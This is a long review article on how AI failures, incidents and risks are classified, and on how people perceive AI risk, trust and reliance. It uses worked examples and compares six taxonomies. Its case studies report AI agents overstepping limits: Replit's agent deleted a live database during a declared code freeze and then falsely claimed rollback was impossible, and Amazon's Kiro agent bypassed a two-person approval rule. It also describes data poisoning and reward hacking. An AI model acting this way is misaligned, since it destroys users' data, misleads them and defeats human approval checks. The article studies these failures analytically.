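# Types of AI failure and how people perceive AI risk

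## AI failure, harm and perceived risk: the basic terms

Research on AI failure studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who use them, fall short of what someone intended or a task required. Research on perceived risk studies how people judge dangers and which ones they will accept. Psychologists developed it around nuclear power and other technologies long before chatbots existed. The two fields overlap wherever a mistake can kill, injure or ruin someone. They share a few terms but do not always use them in the same way, so the terms need some care.

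*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey item in which a host cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes. The chatbot returns a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts and gives no warning. This everyday scenario can illustrate most of the definitions in this section.

An *AI failure* is an event in which an AI system or the people using it do not achieve the intended result or meet the task's requirements. A failure need not hurt anyone. If a host asks an AI system for a recipe without nuts and gets one with nuts, that is a failure even if the host never cooks it.

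A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which failures happen. Li and colleagues class the recipe as a "failure of commonsense reasoning", along with a chatbot telling someone preparing a trivia night that no African country begins with the letter K. Kenya does, but the error results only in one bad quiz question. Two failures can therefore share a mode and still affect people very differently.

*Harm* is the damage itself, here the friend's allergic reaction. It can result from a failure or from misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to hurt or cheat someone and the system does what that person wanted. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the handbook for a public archive of reported AI harms, gives the example of a scam that uses a deepfake (a realistic fabricated video or recording). The tool that generated the deepfake may have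 worked exactly as designed.

### When a failure becomes an incident

An *incident* is a documented event in which a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. If the friend falls ill and nobody reports it, the harm does not count as an incident, and researchers have no record of it to find.

Definitions of "AI incident" differ on whether to include events that nearly caused harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits the term to events that lead to actual harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "AI hazards". Atherton and McGregor count near harm as an incident if something outside the system prevented the damage. Suppose a chatbot gives a host an unsafe recipe, and the host discovers the problem by reading the cereal box when the bowl is already on the table. The host would be such an outside factor. If the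 chatbot had corrected its own mistake and withdrawn the recipe, the event would usually not count, because a built-in safeguard would have worked. Atherton and McGregor also usually treat a wrong answer that no one relies on as just a product error. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes near misses, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. The host's near miss is therefore a hazard under the OECD definition and an incident under Atherton and McGregor's, so anyone comparing totals from two sources has to check which definition each one uses.

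Two more rules in the database guide affect how much readers can conclude from its records. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the host had already planned to use that cereal, the chatbot would not count as a cause of the harm. Editors also record public allegations without independently checking whether every one is true.

### Risk, with a worked example

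*Risk* refers to events that may happen, unlike *failure*, *harm* and *incident*, which describe things that have happened. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST is revising the framework, but it adapted this definition from an older international standard. The definition covers good consequences as well as bad, but most writers on AI risk, including Li and colleagues, mean only the risk of harm.

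Some invented numbers show how the definition works. Suppose that hosts ask a chatbot for recipes before 10,000 dinners with an allergic guest, and that 100 of the recipes contain nuts. In 80 of those cases the host notices, and in 20 the host serves the dish. Two of the 20 guests have a severe reaction. The probability of failure is 100 in 10,000, but the probability of a severe reaction is 2 in 10,000. Now score a severe reaction at 500 units of harm and a merely disappointing dinner at 1. The risk of a severe reaction, per dinner, is

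0.0002 × 500 = 0.1.

If the chatbot also proposes a dish that nobody enjoys before 1,000 of the 10,000 dinners, the risk of disappointment is

0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

On these figures, there are fifty nut failures for every severe reaction, so the failure rate alone is a poor guide to the risk. If a reminder to check ingredients raised the number of alert hosts from 80 to 90, the risk would halve with no change to the recipes. The risk depends on the surroundings as much as on the system. The OECD illustrates this with an explosion at a chemical plant, which is a more serious risk where many people live nearby.

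A single number can obscure differences between risks. The two risks in this example come out equal, but few hosts would treat them that way. They are equal only because someone chose the figure of 500, and a different figure would have made them unequal. Multiplying likelihood by magnitude is also a convention, since NIST describes risk as a function of the two without specifying how to combine them.

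### Why the unit of classification matters

Anyone classifying AI failures must first decide what unit to classify. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that errors, harms, risks and functionality failures are "not interchangeable" as units. They study AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user. Their unit is the breakdown in use, meaning something that goes wrong between a person and an agent and has bad consequences for the people using or encountering the agent.

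In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to merge dozens of published classifications into one. Some classifications sorted causes, with entries such as "Diffusion of responsibility", while others sorted hazards or harms, with entries such as "Noisy Training Data". The team could not map one kind of entry onto the other, so they built two taxonomies (classifications with stated categories and rules for assigning cases to them), one that sorts risks by cause and one that sorts them by domain.

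The recipe shows how much the lists differ. The assignments below are illustrative, except for the failure mode, which Li and colleagues chose.

| Unit | How the nut recipe appears in the list |
|---|---|
| Error | A supposedly nut-free recipe includes a cereal with nuts |
| Failure mode, in the scheme of Li and colleagues | Failure of commonsense reasoning |
| Harm, in the same authors' codebook of risks | Bodily injury, or loss of life |
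| Cause of risk, in the scheme of Slattery and colleagues | AI system; unintentional; after deployment |
| Domain of risk, in the same scheme | False or misleading information, overreliance and unsafe use, or lack of capability or robustness |
| Breakdown in use, the unit of Wang and colleagues | Nothing prompted the host to check before cooking |

A researcher who counts harms will group the recipe with a car crash that broke someone's leg, while one who counts failure modes will group it with the quiz question about Kenya. Both groupings are correct, but the resulting totals will be largely unrelated. Different rows of the table also need different remedies, since better reasoning in the model addresses one and a prompt to read the label addresses another.

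Even a careful scheme can blur cause and consequence. The codebooks of Li and colleagues list over-reliance as both a failure mode and a risk, with the same definition for each. This is defensible, since relying too heavily on a system can cause an accident and can also be a kind of damage in itself. But a reader cannot tell from the label alone which of the two a coder meant.

### Perceived risk, trust, reliance and acceptance

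*Perceived risk* is a person's own judgement of how risky something is. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the risk on a scale, for example from 1 ("not at all risky") to 7 ("extremely risky"). These ratings need not follow probability times magnitude. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) was an early psychometric study of attitudes to technological risk, and the research that grew from such work explains the ratings chiefly by dread and unfamiliarity.

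Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives a standard definition of *trust* as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other researchers define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what someone else does. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions through perceived risk, which a person weighs against the attitude to form the intention. For example, a dinner host with the same opinion of a chatbot on two evenings may follow its recipe when no guest has an allergy and ignore it when one does. Trust is also usually measured with a rating scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of these scales, describes a twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form, and cautions that a high or low score does not by itself establish good judgement.

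*Reliance* is acting on a system's output. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A clerk may distrust a system but use it because the employer requires everyone to.

People can rely on an AI system too much (*over-reliance*) or too little (*under-reliance*). For a person who receives advice from an AI system, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. The host who cooks the nut recipe over-relies, and a host who throws out a safe recipe under-relies. Lee and See give more serious cases from older automation. The crew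 of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See call over-reliance "misuse", but "over-reliance" is the safer term because "misuse" can be confused with the deliberate misuse in incident databases.

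Researchers can measure reliance by observing what people do, but counting how often they agree with the system is not enough, because a person who agrees with correct advice may have already known the answer. Many experiments therefore have participants decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again, so that researchers can compare the two decisions. There are also questionnaires about reliance, but they record how people describe their behavior rather than the behavior itself.

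*Acceptance* is willingness to use a system, to be subject to it or to allow its use. *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?* (Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2023) defines it more narrowly, as the intention or willingness to use, buy or try a good or service. The narrower definition fits a customer better than it fits a pedestrian on a street with driverless cars or a benefits claimant whose file an algorithm scores, because the pedestrian and the claimant are not using or buying anything.

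Stated acceptance is what people tell a researcher they would choose, and observed acceptance is what they do when the system is available to them. Both measures can be accurate even when they differ, as with the person Kelly and colleagues mention who rejects Amazon on ethical grounds but still uses its website. Observed use is weak evidence of consent when people have no alternative or don't know they are using AI, as in Kelly and colleagues' example of a bank's chatbot that passes for a human agent.

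Some recent studies measure both what people say and what they do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group of people about a set of short tasks: "If you need to complete the task, how would you prefer to complete it?" The choices were to work independently or with the help of an AI model. A separate group then did the tasks with a chatbot available, and the researchers recorded who used it. They kept the groups separate because people who have just stated a preference may act to stay consistent with it. As a result, the study can compare only averages and cannot show that any particular person misjudged their own behaviour. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), the same people first described their use of AI and then donated their chat records. This allows a comparison for each person, but only among people willing to share their chats.

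### High-consequence settings

A *high-consequence setting* is a use in which one error can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or large irreversible loss. In driving, an automated system that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill within seconds. In medicine, the error may be a missed diagnosis or a wrong dose, and in defence, a weapon may strike the wrong target. In industrial control, where software runs chemical plants and power stations, a bad setting can cause an explosion. Public benefits also belong on this list, because a family with no savings can lose its home if a system wrongly cuts off its income, and correcting the error later may not get the home back. This harm is harder to see than a crash, since from outside it may look like a routine letter.

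The term "high-consequence setting" describes how a product is used rather than the product itself. The chatbot that supplies quiz questions enters such a setting when the host mentions the allergy, and its developer may never find out.

### What each kind of study can contribute

Classifications built by reasoning can cover failures that have not happened yet, which incident records cannot, but they do not show how often any of these failures will occur. Incident records come from real deployments but include only what somebody noticed and made public. They seldom show how many uses went well, so they cannot yield a failure rate on their own, and Wang and colleagues add that what passed between the person and the system is among the least consistently recorded parts of an entry. An accident investigation can use logs and witnesses to reconstruct a single event in depth, but it does not show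 how typical the event was. Surveys measure perceived risk and stated acceptance, and their results apply to the wider population if the sample is drawn from it at random. Experiments can establish what caused a change in trust or reliance because they assign people at random to different conditions, such as a system that errs and one that does not. However, the stakes are usually small or imaginary, and NIST warns that measurements from a controlled environment may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Field records, such as logs of actual use, show what people do when they face the consequences themselves, but rarely why.

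## Classifications of AI failure built by reasoning

To build a classification by reasoning, an author picks a question about failures in general, works out the possible answers and looks for cases that fit each. Most authors consult press reports as they do this, so their schemes are not sharply distinct from those coded from incident databases. Still, the question comes first, and it affects both the categories and the repairs. Asking whether an attacker was involved, for example, leads to different categories and repairs than asking whether the product ever worked.

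Five schemes from 2019 to 2022 classify AI failures using very different questions. They date from before companies commonly gave AI agents access to live systems, so a failure by an agent is a hard test for them. A sixth scheme, the AI Risk Repository, merges dozens of earlier lists.

### The Replit deletion

Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software-as-a-service businesses, was using it to build an app. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live production database, which by SaaStr's own account held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's platform had no way to enforce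 a freeze, so this one existed only as text in the conversation.

SaaStr had not known that a single database served both the app under development and the live app. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, nevertheless records the loss as permanent.

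Press accounts also repeat the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results. This explanation is weaker evidence for a classification than the deletion, the shared database and the false answer about rollback. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, compare AI-generated explanations with those of split-brain patients, in whom one half of the brain confidently makes up reasons for what the other half did.

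### Attacks, accidents and degrees of blame

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures by whether an adversary set out to cause them. It lists eleven kinds of attack. In a poisoning attack, for example, someone contaminates the data a system learns from. When researchers made 8% of the samples in a medical dataset malicious, the recommended dose of the anticoagulant warfarin changed by 75% for half of the patients.

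In the six unintended failures, a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". One is reward hacking, where a system earns the score its designers set without doing what they wanted. Another is side effects, where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing a goal. The remaining four concern conditions the designers did not prepare for, such as a new environment, a tilted or noisy image, or unrealistic tests.

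Siva Kumar and colleagues built the catalogue because they noticed that developers and lawyers kept treating machine-learning failures as if they were familiar software attacks such as data theft. For each attack, they therefore record whether the attacker bypasses any access control, and in seven of the eleven the attacker does not. Researchers copied one credit-risk model in ten minutes by sending it 1,150 legitimate queries. A law that defines an attack by unauthorised entry could miss this. Microsoft adopted the scheme and gave its engineers a list of threats to check before deployment and its security staff a standard way to classify vulnerabilities.

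Classifying failures by intention is less useful when several people with different intentions contribute to one event. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was producing racist posts within hours. Siva Kumar and colleagues list this as a poisoning attack, while *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) codes it as accidental. Both classifications are reasonable, because some users fed Tay abuse on purpose but Microsoft did not intend it to produce racist posts.

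Scott and Yampolskiy use four separate scales, which they take partly from safety engineering and then try out on reported failures, most of them from 2016 to 2019:

- *Consequences* may be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and may fall on individuals, corporations or communities.
- *Agency* is the degree of human intention behind the failure. It can be accidental (nobody could reasonably have foreseen it), negligent (somebody could have), intentional but without malice, or malicious.
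- *Preventability* runs from trivial to impossible.
- *Lifecycle stage* is the point at which the fault entered, from the first concept to decommissioning.

The scheme assigns each case a string of codes. For instance, the case of an Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray is coded as physical harm to individuals, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced in testing. The scheme is meant to help people choose a response to a failure and focus risk assessments on the right stage of development. The stage matters because, by a rule of thumb Scott and Yampolskiy cite, an error costs ten times as much to fix at each later stage.

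Agency and preventability are the more interesting scales, but also the less reliable ones. Scott and Yampolskiy concede an "unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in both. Hindsight can easily bias the ratings, since nearly any failure looks foreseeable to a rater who already knows how it happened.

### Missing steps and products that never worked

*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) classifies errors by whether someone left out something that should have been there (omission) or did something that should not have been done (commission), and by whether the error lies in the system's input, processing or output. It does not consider blame. The resulting grid has 28 factors. An investigator uses it to reconstruct the path to a failure, and has to rule out input errors before considering processing errors, and processing errors before considering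 output errors.

That order of work affects the result. In one of Chanda and Banerjee's cases, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing truck but did not sound its horn, and the truck scraped it. They classify this as an input failure because the designers left out the scenario, and they recommend using AI to search traffic footage for many more test scenarios. Yet the shuttle's human operator could have moved it or sounded the horn if company policy had not kept the manual controller locked in a storage compartment. Leaving the compartment unlocked would also have cost much less than searching the footage. The grid does include a factor for AI systems that have no way to consult a human, but it is listed under output, so an investigator who starts with input may never consider it.

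In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) classify the ways an AI product can fail to work at all. They object that scholars, journalists and officials tend to assume that deployed AI works and then debate whether it is fair, transparent or too powerful. To challenge this assumption, they present 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, filtered from a public repository of over 800.

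*Impossible tasks* are tasks that no system could do. Some are impossible in concept, such as reading criminality from a face, and others are impossible in practice. Predictive policing, for example, needs accurate data about where and when crimes occur. Raji and colleagues argue that such data will never exist, because police records partly reflect where the police chose to look.

*Engineering failures* come from choices in design, implementation or safety features. Idaho built a formula to set disability benefits after discarding two-thirds of its records as faulty, and the staff who heard appeals felt unqualified to question the result. A smoke alarm that its owner could silence with a wave of the hand had no failsafe against accidental waves, which it needed because perfect gesture detection is impossible.

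*Post-deployment failures* appear only once a system is in use. Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable images. *Communication failures* occur in what sellers claim about a system. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product at its default setting, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, although its promotional material had used 80% or 85%.

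The classification supports a legal argument. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so regulators can rely largely on existing consumer law. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints the classification in a discussion of general-purpose AI.

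In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", arguing that an AI system has to work before it can be dangerous for working too well. This part of their argument has held up poorly, because a system can work well enough to do damage and still be unreliable. Replit's agent was capable enough to build an app and run commands on a database, which allowed it to delete data, but it did not follow a plain instruction.

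### Accidents without a single root cause

Williams and Yampolskiy doubt that looking for a single error is the right approach. They take their alternative from *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argues that accidents are normal in systems that are both *tightly coupled* and *complexly interactive*, because such a system will sooner or later have an accident that its operators cannot make sense of while it is happening. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on one another so closely that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In a complexly interactive system, the parts affect one another in ways that the operators do not expect.

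Dams are tightly coupled but simple. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department seldom brings down the rest. Nuclear plants are both tight and complex. Williams and Yampolskiy turn the idea into a procedure for use before anything has gone wrong. An analyst lists everything the AI system can affect and, for each item, estimates the worst damage by imagining a hostile person at the controls. The analyst then rates coupling and interaction and reads off the risk of a system accident:

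| Coupling | Linear interaction | Moderate interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A separate set of ratings covers the chance of rescue: how quickly the system's output takes effect, how much of its state people can see, how often they look, and how easily they can put things right. Under the rules based on these ratings, the owner should add monitoring if, for example, the output takes effect quickly and people can see little of the system's state. If the system is hard to correct and impossible to switch off, there should be a backup that does not use AI.

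Williams and Yampolskiy's first worked case is a robot vacuum cleaner. They estimated that its movements could cause at most a few hundred dollars of damage and rated the accident risk as medium. By the time the paper appeared, a similar robot had tangled itself in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to help. They report this in a footnote and admit that it exceeds the harm they had thought possible. The incident suggests that estimates of maximum damage depend heavily on what the analyst can imagine.

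A more general objection is that predicting an accident "sooner or later" gives no timeframe. Some organisations run hazardous systems for decades without a major accident, and high reliability theory studies how they do this through redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. Williams and Yampolskiy follow earlier work that reconciles this theory with the view that accidents are inevitable by considering how organisations change over time. Staff under pressure take shortcuts and drift from written procedure, and a good safety record makes everyone relax. When an emergency then requires close coordination, they are out of practice. The earlier work also notes that an inevitable accident may not be due until long after the system has been retired. The grid can therefore rank systems by danger but cannot give an accident rate.

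### The AI Risk Repository

The first release of the AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, according to Slattery and colleagues. The version they published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To organise the risks, the team tried to code them with existing schemes and revised the categories until most entries fitted.

The causal scheme has three questions, and each risk gets exactly one answer to each:

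| Question | Answers, with their share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other the rest |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

These figures are shares of entries in published lists, so they reflect which risks authors thought worth including. Slattery and colleagues say that the Repository does not capture how likely or how severe any risk is. A risk that forty authors copied from one another would have a large share.

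The second scheme sorts risks into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Only the last is mainly about failure in the sense of a system falling short. The domains are divided into 24 subdomains, and the average source document covers 8. The most thorough document covers 20, and at least one covers only one. Over three-quarters of the documents discuss AI system safety, while 7% discuss risks from interactions between AI systems and 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems.

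A merged list also omits any risks its source lists missed. The team excluded documents that covered only one sector, such as medicine, and documents not in English. It has not yet tested whether outsiders would assign new risks to the same categories.

### One deletion in six schemes

The table below applies each scheme to the Replit deletion. The assignments are illustrative, except for the subdomain in the last row, which comes from the AI Incident Database's automatic coding.

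| Scheme | Where the deletion falls | What that suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Unintended failure, closest to side effects or incomplete testing | Test the agent under realistic conditions, including a freeze |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Financial harm to a company; negligent; preventable with some difficulty at most; introduced in design | Assess risks at the design stage |
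| Chanda and Banerjee | Omission in processing: the agent did not stop at an error | Make the software halt on unexpected results |
| Raji and colleagues | Engineering failure: missing safety feature | Add a failsafe; hold the seller to its claims |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | High coupling with moderate or complex interaction; accident risk high or catastrophic | Separate the agent from live data; keep a backup outside its control |
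| Slattery and colleagues | AI system; unintentional; after deployment; lack of capability or robustness | Set technical standards for AI systems |

The schemes differ most over who or what is responsible. In Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme, "agency" always refers to human intention, so someone classifying the case has to find a person or company that should have foreseen the deletion, and the obvious candidate is Replit. Under the Repository's causal scheme, they would most naturally choose "AI system", which leaves out Replit's designers. The choice matters because Slattery and colleagues suggest technical standards for risks that come from AI systems and training requirements for risks that come from human decisions. Their third option, "other", now covers risks that arise between a person and a system, and may fit this case best.

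The choice of subdomain is also debatable. "Lack of capability or robustness" implies that the remedy is a better model. But the agent acted against its user's express wishes, and the Repository has a subdomain for systems that act in conflict with human goals, which implies a need for research on control. "Lack of capability or robustness" is the largest subdomain in the AI Incident Database, with 253 incidents by the database's own count, and may be used as a catch-all.

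Replit's response offers a rough check on the suggestions. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company separated development from production databases and kept the agent to the development side by default. That repair would protect the data even if the model behaved exactly as before, and a reader of Williams and Yampolskiy, or of Raji and colleagues, would have reached it before any other. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation so that it could answer correctly about rollback. Chanda and Banerjee's grid handles the agent's false answer about rollback better than the other classifications do, because it includes a factor for relevant channels of information that the designers left out.

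Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any, but SaaStr pointed out that this would not enforce a freeze. Replit's current documentation describes the production database as read-only by default in the company's database tool. One company's repairs can't show which classification scheme is best. Separating two databases is quicker than making a model follow instructions reliably, so Replit might have chosen the same fix whatever it believed about the cause.

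### Overlaps, agents and the question of purpose

Few of these taxonomies have mutually exclusive categories, although textbooks advise it. Chanda and Banerjee say that omission and commission are not "airtight containers", because design and implementation shape each other. Raji and colleagues put the Idaho benefits formula under both faulty implementation and missing safety features, and IBM's cancer software under both impossible tasks and misrepresented capabilities. The Repository's rules make its causal answers mutually exclusive, but its domains overlap.

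Overlap between categories is harmless in a checklist and may even help, since a hazard that someone misses under one heading can turn up under another. It is a serious defect when the categories are used for counting. A total for "implementation failures" means little if half the cases could equally have gone under "missing safety features", and two coders with different habits would report different trends from the same events.

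Overlap is harder to fix when a single event contains several failures. In the Replit case, the agent failed in at least three ways: it broke the freeze, deleted the data and gave a false answer about recovery. A coder who must give the whole incident one label has to decide which failure is the main one, and none of the schemes has a rule for that.

The classifications also fit some agent failures poorly. Chanda and Banerjee have a factor for a system that cannot consult a human, but none for a system that can and does not. Replit's agent could have asked Lemkin at any moment and had instructions to do so. Wang and colleagues describe another case, from 2025, in which an Amazon engineer's agent, Kiro, was working on a bug with the engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen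 hours. Raji and colleagues' label "missing safety feature" does not fit this case because the safety feature existed.

Williams and Yampolskiy come closest to anticipating such cases. They rate AI systems by autonomy, and a system that pursues goals through repeated action on its environment is at level 2 of 3. For systems at that level or above, they advise ordinary cybersecurity precautions "as if the AI is a weak human adversary". A company that had followed this advice in July 2025 would not have given a coding agent free access to its live records. Other parts of their guide suit software less well. One table predicts damage from the physical energy in a system and from how poorly people understand the technology. A coding agent uses little energy, and if its makers understand it poorly, the table gives medium damage that extends to future generations, which does not fit harm to a list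 of business contacts. The table comes from work on industrial hazards, where energy is a fair guide to how much a machine can destroy.

These classifications raise the question of whether "failure" means anything without an agreed purpose. Chanda and Banerjee define it as a decision that goes against the objectives for which the system was designed, which works if everyone accepts those objectives. Scott and Yampolskiy start from a similar engineering definition, failure to perform an expected function, but they also count Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They acknowledge that the software does what its owners intend, but call it a failure because many Western observers would consider its effects harmful. It would be clearer to call this harm without failure, because if a system "fails" whenever an observer disapproves of its effects, engineers can no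 longer use the word to identify what to repair.

Raji and colleagues, who treat the problem more carefully than the others, consider three definitions of a working product and reject each one. Fitness for the intended use is inadequate when that use is impossible. Meeting the seller's claims is too easy a test if those claims are undemanding. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad, because it would include every ethical complaint about AI. They settle for a list of ways in which products fail to work, without defining what working means.

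The choice of standard mostly doesn't matter in the Replit deletion, but it could in a similar case that went to court. Lemkin required a freeze, and Replit's product had no freeze function. The agent therefore failed completely by the user's instructions, though it broke no rule that the platform could enforce. Masad publicly accepted the user's standard. A company in court might argue that the product's design should be the standard instead, and the answer would then depend on what the company had led its customers to expect.

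### What has replaced the early schemes

The schemes from 2019 to 2022 are now mostly of historical interest, although newer work addresses the same questions. Williams and Yampolskiy had already adapted the four scales of Scott and Yampolskiy to describe a system before it fails. Wang and colleagues review several newer schemes for agents. Microsoft's AI red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, has extended the approach of the 2019 catalogue to agents, and the team's list includes ways of getting around a human approver. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, sorts agent failures by whether they occur in planning, in the choice of a tool or in execution. This resembles Chanda and Banerjee's division into input, processing and output, but it is meant to help catch failures while they are under way, with closer monitoring of high-stakes or irreversible actions. MAST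 covers coordination failures among language-model agents, and its categories come from records of what the agents did.

Wang and colleagues built their own scheme from incident reports, but they also revived a question from normal accident theory by asking what a person can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails. They find that the answer depends on how a company has deployed the agent as well as on the model inside it. The Repository has no successor because it is still being revised. The copy of its domain scheme in the AI Incident Database still has 23 subdomains and lacks the one for risks from interactions among AI systems.

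## Classifications built from incident records and system logs

Researchers can also collect as many recorded failures as they can find and group them by what they have in common. Some use incident databases, which hold mostly press accounts of harm from deployed systems. Others use run logs, which record each step an AI system took on a task. Either source can show which failures recur, but any gaps in the records carry over into the classifications, and press accounts have large gaps.

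### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository are the main archives that people review by hand. Wang and colleagues counted 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in AIID as of 17 June 2026. AIID has grown since then. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July, the last numbered 1618.

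The AI Incident Database (AIID) encourages anyone to submit a report, even if they doubt that the event qualifies. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes how the editors then decide together whether it does. They keep adding rules because AI lacks the clear definitions that aviation has. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, the editors usually add a later article about the same event to the existing entry, because an article counts as evidence and an incident is their own account of one event. By May 2023 they had condensed more than 2,500 reports into 500 incidents. For each incident, they name the developer, the deployer, the people harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved.

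Deciding what counts as one event can be difficult. If a formula wrongly cuts thousands of people's benefits over several years, an editor could record one incident or thousands. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 entries and found that some patterns of incident remain ambiguous however well they are edited.

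AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A failure that a company keeps quiet therefore does not qualify. Each entry has a summary, links to sources, and fields for the system's purpose, its developer and deployer, the harms and the responses. The repository also covers algorithms and automation that many people would not call AI.

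The OECD runs a much larger monitor, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Software compiles it from news articles.

These archives grow partly because people search harder for incidents, so a quarter with many new entries is poor evidence that AI systems failed more often. AIID added 109 entries from February to April 2026, but many describe older events. During those months, Atherton was searching news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe and the Balkans for incidents that the database had missed.

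### From press report to coded cause

Readers of a press report can nearly always learn what a system was for, often get some idea of how it worked, and seldom find out why it failed. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures that follows this order. An annotator tags the system's goal, then its technology, then the technical causes of the failure, using each answer to narrow down the next.

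In one example of the method, Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software had translated as "attack them". The annotator identifies the system's goal, translation, from articles about the incident, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and considers specialist knowledge of translation software. The annotator also learns from the articles that Facebook had moved to neural networks and that the many dialects of Arabic cause trouble for such systems. The annotator then infers that the error had two causes, too little training data and a bias in the patterns the system learned from it.

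Nobody outside Facebook could confirm either cause. Annotators therefore label every tag "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if it is only likely to be right. They also link each tag to a passage in the article and explain their reasoning, so that others can dispute it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the tags were "potential". That figure includes the tags for goals, which are rarely in doubt, so the share for causes alone is presumably higher.

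Labeling causes as "potential" is an honest way to handle missing evidence, but the causes are still hard to count. The average incident received 3.78 potential causes. Annotators who look up earlier cases could also repeat a guess until it looks like a pattern. If the first few translation failures are tagged "limited training data", the next annotator sees that tag before deciding. Pittaras and McGregor plan to treat disagreement among annotators as a sign that a cause is obscure, but this would not expose an error that everyone had copied from the same earlier entry.

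Coding by hand is also slow. An incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator had to create new tags, and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable tags existed. Software is much faster. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives provisional results for 988 incidents that software coded using the causal questions of the AI Risk Repository. The software classified an AI system as the cause in 71% of incidents, a much larger share than in the published lists that the Repository merges. It placed 97% of incidents after deployment, which is almost inevitable in a database of harm from deployed systems.

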